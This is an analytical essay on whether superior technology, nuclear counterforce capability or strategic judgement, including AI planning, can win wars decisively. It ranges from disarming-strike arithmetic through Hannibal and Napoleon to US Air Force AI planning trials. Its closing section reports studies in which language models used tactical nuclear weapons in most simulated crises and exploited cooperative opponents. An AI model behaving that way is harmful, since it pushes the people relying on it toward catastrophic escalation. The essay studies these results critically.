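A lead of a few months can decide a war if the war happens in those months. This favours the attacker, which can wait until its new weapon is ready and strike before the enemy can counter it. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones hidden in trucks to attack bombers at bases deep inside Russia. The attack worked because the bases had no defences against small drones. It would be harder to repeat, but a surprise that works only once could be enough if it destroyed something the enemy couldn't replace. Even a long lead can easily go to waste, as the American lead in precision weapons largely did.

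A country can also stay ahead by renewing its lead. Arvia lost the last version of the invented war because Boria's countermeasure cut its ratio from 2.5 to 2 after six months. Suppose instead that Arvia introduces an innovation every nine months, restoring the ratio to 2.5 each time, and Boria still needs six months to counter each one. Boria then runs out of troops in month 21, and Arvia has about 17,000 left. To win, Arvia needs the higher ratio a little more than half the time. A new weapon once a year would give it that ratio only half the time, so the two sides would be about evenly matched.

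A military can't keep its lead by innovating if the enemy innovates just as fast, as both sides have in Ukraine. It also has to be able to field new technology quickly. Ruzic says Western weapons usually take five to ten years to go from concept to deployment, which is far too slow when advances are copied or countered within a year or two. Software is easier to change, and German companies already update their drones in Ukraine based on what happened in combat.

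## How nuclear weapons and occupation limit victory

If a military lead lasts long enough to beat the enemy's army, the first three premises of the argument for quality hold. The fourth premise is that beating the enemy's army produces the political result the winner wanted. That may not happen if the losing government still has nuclear weapons, or if its people won't accept the government the winner installs.

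### Second-strike capability

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. The United States protects this ability by keeping missiles in hardened silos and on submarines and by arming bombers. Russia and China also put missiles on trucks, and Britain relies on submarines alone. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026 that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

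A country with nuclear weapons can lose every battle and still destroy its enemy's cities. Its threat to do so is hard to believe early in a war over a distant island, because carrying it out would bring the country's own destruction over something small. The threat becomes easier to believe as the winning army nears the capital and the losing leaders have less left to lose. The side with the better conventional military therefore runs a greater risk of nuclear attack as it gets closer to destroying its enemy.

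Economic superiority doesn't remove this limit. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together produce about 1,000 times as much as North Korea. Winter-Levy points out that these advantages have given the richer countries little power over Russia or North Korea on the issues each government cares about most.

### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

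An attacker could avoid nuclear retaliation by destroying all of the enemy's nuclear weapons first. If the enemy has 40 launchers and the attacker has an independent chance p of finding and destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is p⁴⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 40 | Average number left |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13% | 2 |
| 99% | 67% | 0.4 |
| 99.9% | 96% | 0.04 |

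Silos are easy to find but hard to destroy. Daryl Press estimates in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* that two American warheads had about a 79 percent chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985 and have about a 96 percent chance now. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) counts 320 silos in China's three new fields. If those silos are as hard as the Russian ones, attacking each with two warheads would leave about 13 intact. The United States would use 640 of its roughly 1,800 deployed warheads in that attack, and China could launch some of its missiles before they arrived.

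The 40 launchers might also all survive or all be destroyed. Suppose the attack can fail only if the enemy has fooled the attacker's whole surveillance system, and the chance of that is 5 percent. The attacker still has a 95 percent chance of destroying any particular launcher, but the chance of destroying all 40 rises from 13 percent to 95 percent. But if the attack fails, all 40 survive. The attacker has no good way to check the 5 percent figure, because nobody can rehearse the attack against the real target.

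Missile defence could stop some of the surviving missiles. According to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the United States has 44 interceptors to defend its territory, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting. Firing four at one missile would stop it about 96 percent of the time if their failures were independent. With one warhead on each launcher, this defence would raise the attacker's chance of escaping all retaliation from 13 percent to about 92 percent.

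That result does not hold once the missiles carry decoys. If each missile releases ten convincing decoys, two surviving missiles present 22 objects, and the defence has only two interceptors for each object. At least one real warhead then gets through about 36 percent of the time. Interceptors of the same design probably also share weaknesses, so their failures would not be independent.

An attacker could also try to stop the order to retaliate. A 50 percent chance of doing so would raise its chance of avoiding retaliation from the original 13 percent to about 56 percent, because no surviving launcher would receive the order. But nuclear powers have planned for this. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation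 if the leadership was dead. An attacker that cut communications might gain some time, but it could not count on preventing retaliation.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how good the odds must be. If π is the chance of complete success, D is the damage from retaliation after a failure, and I is the cost of the attack itself, the prize must be worth at least

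(I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π

Without I, taking a 13 percent chance makes sense only if the prize is worth nearly seven times the damage. At 67 percent, the prize must be worth about half the damage, which could still mean half the value of many cities. The formula treats waiting as safe, but a government that expected a nuclear attack at any moment might accept much worse odds.

Some American strategists would also settle for partial success. *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power* (Acton and Panda 2026) explains that US war plans include strikes on enemy nuclear forces to limit damage to the United States. Losing two cities is clearly better than losing twenty, but a president who could avoid the war altogether would have to want something very badly to accept losing two.

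### The case that AI could expose hidden weapons

Press argues that computers are making it easier to find hidden weapons and to hit silos. Satellites, drones, underwater vehicles and ground sensors collect far more data than they did in the Cold War, and AI can pick out faint patterns in it. Greater accuracy also makes an attack easier for leaders to contemplate. When a missile's typical miss distance halves, a warhead with an eighth of the explosive power is as effective against a silo. Detonating that smaller warhead in the air would also produce little or no fallout.

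*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) presents the strongest recent version of this case. Pimpale thinks disarming strikes have been physically possible but too expensive, and that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. Much of that cost is engineering, testing and paperwork. If an interceptor costs $10 million and a missile costs $1 million, the attacker can add missiles for less than the defender spends to stop them. That reverses if AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000 and the enemy lacks the same AI.

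The leading country could then afford radar satellites that look for the wakes of submarines, laser satellites that can detect submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones to follow them. It could also put about 100,000 interceptors into orbit. The attack Pimpale describes is a surprise attack in peacetime, when mobile launchers are in their garrisons and most submarines are in port. Missiles fired from submarines near the enemy's coast would arrive in under ten minutes, while the enemy's leaders need at least 15 minutes to assess the warning and order a response. Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead in AI could be ready to attack in two to five years.

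The AI part of this may be ready before the mid-2030s. Pimpale expected AI to complete software tasks of several days by itself only in the early 2030s, but AI already often finishes tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Building and launching the satellites would still take time, even if designing them cost almost nothing.

### Concealment, decoys and more warheads

Submarines are hard to find even with better software, because radar barely penetrates seawater and modern submarines are quiet compared with the noise of the ocean. A navy can also play recorded submarine sounds underwater to create false targets. Russia and China keep their missile submarines fairly close to home, where their forces can attack the enemy's sensors.

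The Soviet Union temporarily lost this contest. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. But according to Winter-Levy, the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal.

Mobile missile launchers have to hide from satellites that pass overhead more and more often. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) describes a commercial constellation of 21 satellites that photographs a target about six times a day, which its owner plans to raise to as many as 30. Even with 30 evenly spaced passes a day, a truck driving at 40 km an hour could cover 32 km between passes. Radar satellites could shorten that interval and see through clouds, but crews can use tunnels, netting and decoys. *Tracking Mobile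 Missiles from Space* (MacDonald) finds that simple changes in how crews operate can already keep these missiles safe, and that technical countermeasures could do so into the near future.

AI can also help with hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes Edward Geist's view that AI could improve deception and act as a "fog of war machine". Fetter and Sankaran say that large satellite constellations could make communications and attack-warning systems harder to knock out.

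An interceptor in orbit spends most of its time too far away to reach a missile during launch, so a defense needs many of them. Stein and colleagues calculate that stopping just four fast-burning North Korean missiles would take more than 5,000 interceptors, under assumptions they consider reasonable. North Korea may not be able to build such missiles yet. Stopping missiles from China's silos would take several thousand to tens of thousands. About a fifth of the interceptors would fall out of orbit or fail every year.

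These estimates don't rule out Pimpale's 100,000 interceptors. At $1.3 million each, the lowest price Stein and colleagues consider, the interceptors would cost $130 billion, excluding launch, which a superpower could afford over several years. But Stein and colleagues expect the real price to be much higher. An enemy could also shoot down interceptors to open a gap in the constellation. A 1990 study from Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, estimated that undefended interceptors in orbit would cost about 40 times as much as the small ground-launched weapons used to destroy them.

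Adding warheads is another answer, and China is already doing it. Its arsenal grew from the low 200s in 2019 to the low 600s in 2024, and the Pentagon expects more than 1,000 by 2030. American planners generally assign two warheads to each silo, so they need two more for every silo China fills. Acton and Panda note that the United States has recently made fewer than ten plutonium cores a year for new warheads. The US reserve of nearly 2,000 stored warheads would help for a while.

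The case for concealment is stronger, at least for Russia and China. The attacker needs to find nearly every weapon at the same time, because a few surviving weapons are enough for the defender. Most of what Pimpale proposes would also take years to build, and the enemy could see it being built and respond. Better software for analysing data that satellites already collect is more worrying, because the enemy might not notice it. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) raises a related worry about weapons that change slowly. The first American Columbia-class missile submarine is due in 2031, and the class should serve until late in the century.

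A false belief that AI has exposed hidden weapons could still cause a war, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns. A government that fears a disarming strike may disperse its launchers, let junior commanders fire them or plan to launch at the first warning. Any of these steps makes retaliation more likely to succeed but also raises the risk of an accident. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that a weaker state that is falling further behind might automate the decision to launch.

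### Iraq, Afghanistan and the limits of occupation

Most countries have no nuclear weapons, but beating their armies may still not produce the government the winner wants. In 2003 American-led forces took Baghdad in three weeks. Fewer than 150 American troops died before President Bush declared major combat over on 1 May, and more than 4,000 died over the next eight years. In Afghanistan, the United States and its local allies drove the Taliban from the main cities in about two months in 2001. The Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021 from a government that officially had about 300,000 soldiers and police.

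Weisiger argues that the United States didn't fail in either country for lack of military capacity. That is clearly true of its ability to win battles, but having too few troops may have been part of the problem. The minimum suggested in American counterinsurgency doctrine has been 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants. Iraq had about 25 million people in 2003, so it would have needed 500,000, and the invaders had roughly 150,000. The evidence for this ratio is thin, but guarding streets and protecting local officials plainly takes a lot of people, and better missiles don't reduce the number much. By the same ratio, occupying a country with Russia's population would take almost three million.

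Many Iraqis and Afghans saw the new governments as corrupt, foreign or loyal to a rival group, and more troops would not have settled who had the right to govern. Weisiger doubts that AI-written propaganda would solve this problem, since people who suspect a message comes from a foreign machine may resist harder.

Occupation can succeed. West Germany and Japan became stable democracies after 1945. Both had lost a total war, kept experienced civil servants and had reason to fear the Soviet Union. Iraq has held regular elections since 2005, although its governments have often been closer to Iran than Washington wanted. A winner can also limit its demands. In 1866 Prussia mainly wanted Austria out of German affairs, which the Austrian emperor could concede while keeping his throne.

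### What a superior side can still win

Threats alone have a poor record against nuclear powers. War on the Rocks explains that a nuclear threat against a country with a secure second strike is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be irrational. Sanctions and cyberattacks have done little better on the issues those countries care about most, though they may win smaller concessions. Pimpale thinks a country able to disarm its rival could get its way without firing. Such a country would be in a much stronger position, but the United States gained limited leverage from its atomic monopoly after 1945 and later lost in Vietnam to an enemy with no nuclear weapons.

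Limited wars leave a better army more room to use its advantage. Cold War strategists described a "stability-instability paradox", in which two countries that both fear nuclear war may feel freer to fight small wars. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* lists it among the old ideas that still help in thinking about AI. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, India used artillery and aircraft to retake mountain posts at Kargil from Pakistan. It kept its forces on its own side of the line dividing Kashmir. Acton and Panda point out that Ukraine seized part of Russia's Kursk region in 2024 even though it has no nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons.

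A superior force can also fight a nuclear rival over a third country, because the rival's survival may not be at stake. But the superior side can't easily know in advance how much the rival cares. American forces could sink a Chinese invasion fleet off Taiwan without landing troops in China, but the Chinese government regards Taiwan as its own territory, and its leaders might fear losing power if they lost the war.

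## What better strategic judgement can and cannot win

Germany had a better plan than France in 1940, but it also had more aircraft, more radios and quicker commanders, so its victory doesn't show what the plan was worth by itself. Most wars mix strategic judgement with other advantages, but a thought experiment can separate them.

Suppose Arvia and Boria have identical armies. Their commanders read the same intelligence reports at the same time, and their orders reach the troops equally fast. The only difference is that Arvia's commander is better at choosing where, when, how and whether to fight. If Boria's commander made no mistakes, the best Arvia's commander could do would be to make none either, and the two sides would be level. Arvia's advantage therefore comes entirely from mistakes by Boria's commander, such as sending fuel to the wrong place or dividing the army.

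If Boria divides its army, how much Arvia gains depends on the kind of fighting. Under the square law, beating the two halves one after the other helps Arvia as much as doubling the quality of its own force. Under the linear law, Arvia gains nothing, because it trades losses one for one in both fights.

### Matching pennies

Game theorists use a game called matching pennies to study this kind of contest. Two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. Arvia wins a point if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. If Boria plays heads 60 percent of the time, Arvia's best reply is to play heads every time, which gains on average

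0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2 points per round

If Boria plays heads and tails equally often and at random, Arvia averages zero whatever it plays, so better judgement doesn't help it. In the same way, an attacker can exploit a defender who usually guards the northern road, but can't outguess one who picks a road at random.

Exploiting a habit is also risky. Playing heads every time makes Arvia predictable, and if Boria notices and switches to tails, Arvia loses a point each round. Boria might have favored heads deliberately to lure Arvia into playing this way.

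The better side is also more likely to be ahead after more rounds. With a 60 percent chance of winning each round, Arvia has a 60 percent chance of being ahead after one round, 68 percent after five and about 98 percent after 101. A war has very few decisions as important as where to make the main attack, so a better commander can easily get those wrong through bad luck. Decisions about where to send ammunition or place a battery come up thousands of times, so skill helps more reliably there.

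### Unfamiliar moves

Human commanders have given better ones plenty to exploit, because none of them chooses perfectly at random. Doctrine, habit and politics make armies predictable, and some make mistakes much worse than slightly favouring one option. In 1991, for example, the Iraqis left their crews without warning of an attack.

Matching pennies also has only two moves, and both players know them. *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity and the Unpredictability of War* (Beyerchen, 1992) points out that in war, unlike in chess, opponents often try to change the rules. Choosing at random between two roads protects a defender only if the attacker can't find a third route, such as a track over the hills.

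In *From Deception to Attrition* (2020), Dumitru Minzarari, a former Moldovan defence official, thinks machines will be especially good at finding such tracks. He compares a commander's options to a range of hills, with better plans higher up. People tend to stop at the nearest decent hill, which may hide a taller one, whereas a computer can search much more of the range. He cites the Go program AlphaGo, which surprised top players with a move they thought no human would make.

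Minzarari's main example is a force of 30 that beats a force of 100. The smaller force must destroy more than 3.3 enemies for each loss, and he thinks it can do so by controlling "lethal exposure", meaning how easily each side can locate and hit the other. Under the square law, each of its fighters would have to be about 11 times as effective as an opponent, which is more than the ninefold edge that RAND considers the practical limit for weapons. Concealment might achieve this, since unseen ambushers may suffer hardly any losses. But Minzarari says that controlling exposure also takes better knowledge of the battlefield and faster movement, and Arvia has neither in the thought experiment. He doesn't estimate how much judgement alone could achieve.

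An unfamiliar move is also most useful the first time. Afterwards the enemy knows about the track over the hills and can guard it.

### Hannibal and the Roman refusal to fight

The Carthaginian general Hannibal is perhaps the best example of a commander who won by understanding his enemies. He invaded Italy in 218 BC and beat the Romans three times before Cannae. There, in August 216 BC, his 50,000 troops faced about 86,000. According to Devereaux (2025), in *The Importance of the Battle of Cannae*, most Roman commanders wanted a victory before their year in office ended and would attack given even a modest opportunity.

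At Cannae, Hannibal pushed his lighter infantry forward in the centre and put his heavier African infantry on either side. The Romans drove the centre back and marched into the gap. The Africans then turned to attack the Roman flanks, and Hannibal's cavalry closed in from behind. By Livy's figures, the Romans lost 47,700 killed and 19,300 captured, while about 8,000 of Hannibal's men died. Counting prisoners, the loss-exchange ratio was more than 8 to 1 in Hannibal's favour, although the Romans had better equipment and far more infantry.

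Rome refused to surrender. Within a month it had four new legions, though they included freed slaves and convicts, according to Dickinson College Commentaries' *Nepos, Life of Hannibal*. It had 110,000 men in the field in 215 BC and 185,000 by 212 BC. Some Roman armies avoided big battles with Hannibal and interfered with his supplies. Other armies recaptured the allied towns that had joined him and attacked Carthaginian Spain. This strategy gave Hannibal far fewer chances to use his judgement, which was still better than the Romans'.

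Devereaux concludes that Rome's advantage in resources was too large for even Hannibal to overcome. Going by his own figures, though, numbers seem to have been only part of the reason. Carthage had about 165,000 men in 215 BC, about 50% more than Rome had that year. But Hannibal could lead only one army, and Carthage's other armies usually lost. They won a major victory in Spain in 211 BC, but by 206 BC Carthage had lost all its territory there. Rome then invaded North Africa, Carthage called Hannibal home, and Scipio beat him at Zama in 202 BC.

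Carthage also had weaker alliances than Rome. Hannibal correctly saw Rome's reliance on its Italian allies for about half its soldiers as a weakness. Some of them changed sides after Cannae, but when one town joined Hannibal, its local rivals often had more reason to stay with Rome. Rome had built its position in Italy over nearly three centuries, while Hannibal's family had ruled in Spain for barely two decades, and their subjects there deserted after defeats.

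### Napoleon and the plan to avoid him

Napoleon won wars as well as battles. His victory at Austerlitz broke up an enemy coalition in 1805. He then crushed Prussia, which lost 165,000 men in little over a month (Leggiere 2003, *From Berlin to Leipzig*). Russia asked for terms after Friedland in 1807.

Napoleon's enemies copied what they could. Austria and Prussia organised their armies into corps, as he had, so that large formations could march separately and fight together. By August 1813 Prussia had also added a militia of about 120,000 to its regular army. After one battle that spring, he remarked that "these animals have learned something", but he continued to underestimate them.

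When fighting resumed after a summer armistice, Napoleon had about 422,000 men in the field and the Allies (mainly Russia, Prussia, Austria and Sweden) had about 530,000. To offset this, the French would have needed to be 1.6 times as effective under the square law, or 1.3 times under the linear law. Leggiere thinks Napoleon's generalship was more than enough to balance the numbers. The Allies respected it too, and in their Trachenberg Plan they agreed to avoid fighting him if possible. They placed three armies in an arc around him in Saxony. Whichever army he approached would retreat, while the other two threatened his flanks and supply lines. The Allies would attack his marshals when he was elsewhere.

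Leggiere's figures for one week in August show how this worked:

| Battle | French commander | Winner | Loser's approximate losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross Beeren, 23 August | Oudinot | Allies | 3,000 |
| Katzbach, 26 August | Macdonald | Allies | 15,000 |
| Dresden, 26–27 August | Napoleon | French | Over 30,000 |
| Hagelberg, 27 August | Girard | Allies | 6,000 |
| Kulm, 30 August | Vandamme | Allies | 15,000 |

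Napoleon won the biggest battle, but France lost about 39,000 men in the four defeats. Marshal Ney lost another battle at Dennewitz on 6 September. For most of that month, the Prussian general Blücher advanced against Macdonald and withdrew each time Napoleon appeared (History of War, *Buildup to the battle of Leipzig, 25 September -15 October 1813*). *The 1813 Campaign in Central Europe* (Colson and Mikaberidze, 2022) calls this the first Allied plan that Napoleon could not overcome, and says he "chased phantoms" for six weeks. In October he let the Allies surround him at Leipzig, hoping for a decisive battle, and lost Germany.

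The Duke of Wellington used to say that Napoleon's presence on a battlefield was worth 40,000 men. Even if he was right, 40,000 men was less than a tenth of the French army in Germany, and Napoleon could be on only one battlefield at a time.

Leggiere also blames Napoleon's judgement. Napoleon was fixated on capturing Berlin and committed seven infantry and two cavalry corps to the attempt and to protecting it. With a few of those corps at Dresden, he might have crushed the main Allied army. The campaign is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that opponents can get round a superior strategist, because Napoleon was not always one in 1813. A year earlier, he had made an even worse decision about whether to fight at all when he invaded Russia and lost about 500,000 soldiers.

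### More than ten years of winning

Hannibal and Napoleon both lost in the end, but each kept an advantage for more than a decade. Hannibal stayed in Italy for about 15 years, and Napoleon's run of success lasted from his first Italian campaign in 1796 until 1812. His enemies worked out how to beat him in 1813, too late to help the countries that fought him in 1806. Germany, by comparison, had its first dreadnought in service less than three years after Britain's.

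An enemy can start avoiding battle with a great commander much sooner than it can produce one of its own. Rome first tried avoiding battle in 217 BC, under Quintus Fabius Maximus, only a year after Hannibal arrived. But the policy was unpopular, and the Romans abandoned it and then lost at Cannae. Avoiding battle also requires room to retreat and somewhere else to win. Prussia had neither in October 1806, when Napoleon reached Berlin less than two weeks after beating its army.

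Choosing two famous losers also biases the evidence, as Nolan's list of battles did. Alexander the Great conquered the Persian Empire in about four years, although it was much larger than his own kingdom. Before Alexander's first battle there, Memnon, a Greek general in Persian service, advised the Persians to burn the crops and withdraw. They fought instead and lost, and the Persian king later lost two more big battles to Alexander. The plan that worked against Hannibal might have worked against Alexander if the Persians had adopted it.

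Napoleon's peace terms helped drive beaten enemies to fight him again. The settlement of 1807 cut Prussia's population from 9.8 million to 4.9 million, and he later limited its army to 42,000 men. Prussia changed sides soon after his invasion of Russia failed. A commander with superhuman skill at winning battles could make the same political mistake, so strategic judgement has to include knowing what terms a beaten enemy will accept.

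### Friction and small events

Even a perfect judge of the enemy has to act through an army. Clausewitz wrote in *On War*, "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult." Fog can keep a report from reaching the general, and rain can turn a three-hour march into an eight-hour one and leave the cavalry stuck in the mud. An army consists of individuals, and even the least important can cause a delay. Because of this friction, Clausewitz warned generals not to expect precise results.

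Small delays add up quickly in a complicated plan. If a plan has 20 independent steps, each with a 95 percent chance of going right, the whole plan has only a 36 percent chance of going right. With five such steps, the chance is 77 percent. A good planner may therefore choose the simpler plan even if the complicated one would achieve more if every step went right.

Some small events also have very large consequences. Beyerchen compares war to a pendulum swinging above three magnets. It obeys simple physical laws, but the slightest change in its starting position can send it along a different path. Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa (1991), in *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models*, found similar behaviour in a simple simulation in which commanders followed fixed rules for sending reinforcements according to how the battle was going. Strengthening one side could make its result worse. The fixed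 rules probably exaggerate the problem, since a sensible human might notice that a reinforcement was about to make things worse.

Extra intelligence does little to reduce this kind of uncertainty. If errors in a forecast doubled every day, for example, a planner who knew the starting position twice as accurately could forecast one day further ahead, and one who knew it a thousand times as accurately could forecast about ten days further.

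But some things in war are easier to predict than others. As Beyerchen notes, somebody watching the pendulum can anticipate the kind of pattern it will make, though not its exact path. Nobody in 1942 could have forecast which Soviet division would hold its ground the next summer, but a planner with good production figures could have seen that Germany would be short of tanks.

Friction need not affect both sides equally. Watts found that it persisted in the Gulf War and doesn't expect technology to reduce it in future wars. He may be right about the total amount, but the Iraqis suffered far more from friction in 1991 than the Americans did. The side that plans better can try to make the enemy's plans go wrong more often than its own.

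### Reserves and hedging

A commander can prepare for events without being able to predict them. Suppose ten divisions must guard two roads, and it takes six to stop an attack on either. If the commander puts five on each road, an attack on either will succeed. If the commander puts three on each road and keeps four in reserve between them, the defence can have seven divisions on whichever road the enemy attacks, provided the reserve arrives in time.

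An army that hedges gains less if everything goes well, because its plan allows for failure and the troops it holds in reserve aren't fighting. Foch accepted smaller gains in 1918, when he stopped each offensive after a few days instead of hoping for a breakthrough. Germany did the opposite in 1940, when it gambled by sending most of its tanks through the Ardennes because its generals expected to lose a long war anyway.

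A side with better judgement should usually hedge more than its opponent. In matching pennies, Arvia's small edge gives it only a 60 percent chance of winning a single round but makes it almost certain to be ahead after 101, so it should avoid staking everything on one decision. In a war, though, more rounds take more time, which Boria can use to replace its losses and study Arvia's habits. Boria can also refuse further battles, as Rome did. The better commander has to choose between a quick war that depends heavily on luck and a longer one that gives the enemy more chances to adapt.

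### Mosaic warfare

Some American strategists hope to avoid attrition by making decisions faster and better. Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020) make this case in detail in *Mosaic Warfare*, written for DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. They argue that American forces concentrate on destroying enough of the enemy that it can no longer fight, and should instead give enemy commanders several urgent problems at once, so that they can't respond properly to any of them.

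The idea requires breaking up large, expensive units into many smaller ones that can combine in different ways. For example, a frigate and several unmanned vessels might replace a group of three destroyers. Because a human staff would struggle to manage so many units, a commander would set the tasks and a computer would assign them. Units would "bid" for each task according to their position and equipment, much as a ride-hailing app matches drivers with passengers. The commander would choose from the plans the computer proposed.

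The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), which employed the three authors, tried this in three wargames set in about 2035. In each, a Mosaic team and a Traditional team commanded American forces of roughly equal capability against the same enemy. The hardest game involved missiles and radars in Tanzania and Kenya, protected by aircraft, ships and air defences.

Both teams in that game wanted to attack in many places at once. The Traditional team lost too many expensive units in its first attacks, so it had to take on the defences one after another and had not reached its objectives when the game ended. The Mosaic team planned faster, made more attacks at the same time, and reached its objectives after two of the three phases. It lost more units than the Traditional team, but most were small or unmanned, and its total losses cost less than a third as much.

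These results are encouraging, but they don't show that better decisions can replace attrition. The enemy had no live players and followed a script that the organisers could adjust. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the games therefore never tested the idea's central claim, that a Mosaic force confuses enemy commanders. A scripted enemy is like a matching-pennies player who can't notice that its opponent has learned its habits.

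Besides making different decisions, the Mosaic team had different equipment, a computer planner and more people, any of which could have helped it win. In the last game, the Traditional players closed part of the gap in the number of attacks just by letting subordinates make more decisions. The organisers assumed that engineers would have solved the problems of communications, autonomous systems and computer planning, and that supplies would not be a problem. The assumption about supplies was easier to make because the fighting lasted less than a month. The Mosaic team also lost more units than its rival, so its success is partly an argument for large numbers of cheap weapons.

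Some theoretical work supports the value of small units. *Findings on Mosaic Warfare from a Colonel Blotto Game* (Grana, Lamb and O'Donoughue, 2021) studies a game in which two commanders divide their forces among several battlefields, and whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it. Suppose each side has six units for three battlefields, but Boria can move its units only in blocks of three. If Boria sends one block to each of two battlefields, chosen at random, Arvia can send four units to one battlefield and one to each of the others. Arvia then wins two of the three battlefields two-thirds of the time, with no advantage in numbers or information. If Boria puts all six units on one battlefield, Arvia always wins the other two with the same split.

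In the basic version of the game, the advantage of better strategic judgement shrinks as the forces get larger, according to Grana and colleagues, because an army with hundreds of blocks can divide itself finely. The advantage persists if units have several capabilities and some battlefields need one capability more than another, which seems closer to real war.

Clark and colleagues also warn that confusing the enemy is dangerous, because a government that can't tell what American forces are doing may expect an attack and strike first. They want future games to include live opponents and enemies with mosaic forces of their own. If both sides had such forces, neither could count on the other being slow and predictable, and the result would probably depend more on how many cheap units each could build and replace.

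## Whether superior AI would win decisively

The Mosaic games assumed that a dependable computer planner would exist by about 2035. The US Air Force was already testing prototypes in 2025, in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH).

### Planning tests in the US Air Force

In DASH-2, planners chose which aircraft and weapons should attack a set of targets. Military staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced 10 in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). That is about 400 times as many plans per minute, but some of the AI's plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, said the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather.

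The Air Force's own account is more favorable. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software was about as accurate as people after two weeks of development. Both accounts could be right, since the human plans presumably had mistakes too. Henley adds that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem from each company, and an officer who spent ten seconds checking each one would need 50 minutes per problem.

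Later in 2025, DASH-3 set harder problems, such as protecting a Navy ship adrift without power. The Air Force judged 97 percent of the best tool's plans viable, compared with 48 percent of the human plans. People took about 19 minutes and the AI took less than one.

The experiment put the human planners at a disadvantage. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* reports that the organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone had to absorb about 20 pages of briefing documents and work with unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and data. The AI tools got the same briefing, but the company with the best tool had first reformatted every spreadsheet and rewritten the text so that its software could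 use them. The 97 percent figure is also for the best of several tools, while the 48 percent figure covers the human plans in general. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* quotes a lieutenant who called some of the AI's plans "about 80% solutions".

Proposing courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing a plan that units can carry out. If each step took 20 minutes, the whole process would take 260 minutes, and cutting one step to a minute would save only 7 percent. Software that cut every step to a minute would reduce the total to 13 minutes, which would be a large advantage, but nobody has demonstrated this.

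The DASH tests measured staff work more than strategic judgement. The Air Force scored each plan without a live opponent trying to defeat it. Hitler's staff could have written a viable plan for sending the panzers to Kiev in 1941 even if Kiev was the wrong place to send them.

### Language models in wargames

Games against an opponent test judgement more directly. In *Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026), people and language models played a version of the Colonel Blotto game. Each entrant divided 100 campaign trips among nine states and tried to win more states than the opponent. When models first joined, people submitted all of the top ten entries. Only a few models took part in that round, so they had fewer chances of a high place, but people still did better when the organisers matched the numbers of people and models. The models mostly submitted simple, stereotyped divisions.

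Those entries date from autumn 2025, so newer models might well win. In the all-human tournament, the best entry scored about 81 percent of the available points against 204 others. No entry could expect more than half against opponents who randomised perfectly, as in matching pennies. Most entrants were predictable enough to lose to a single plan, although more than half had studied mathematics, science or computing. The same plan won the next tournament. An AI that got good at finding such plans could exploit many human habits.

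AI models also have habits that an enemy could learn. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London describes an earlier study of nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated games where two players can cooperate or betray each other. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating and did disastrously among hostile ones. Anthropic's Claude was more flexible. A stable habit is a serious weakness in a military adviser, because an enemy that obtained a copy of the model could practise against it thousands of times, which is impossible with a human commander.

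Payne's own study had three leading models play against each other in simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that this is weak evidence of how human leaders would behave. They suspect the models learned from published writing on nuclear strategy, which has a lot about threats and very little about accepting defeat. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a game in which AI players led two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute. They think nobody knows yet why models behave this way. But a government that let a model advise it on whether to fight would need to know how the model behaves, whatever the explanation.

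People can also make a model's mistakes worse. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a team at the US Army War College using an AI planning system in July 2025. The system's first plan looked sensible but ignored limits on resources. The players took half an hour to notice the problem, and even then one of them objected, "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost the game because of the delay. Wilcox and Metcalf admit that their evidence is anecdotal. They also argue that such systems, by their nature, can't deal with unprecedented situations. Their example is an exercise in which the AI failed to bring up Taiwan, but the students in that exercise failed to bring it up too. The system ran GPT-4o, which is several generations old, so this is weak evidence about what AI can never do.

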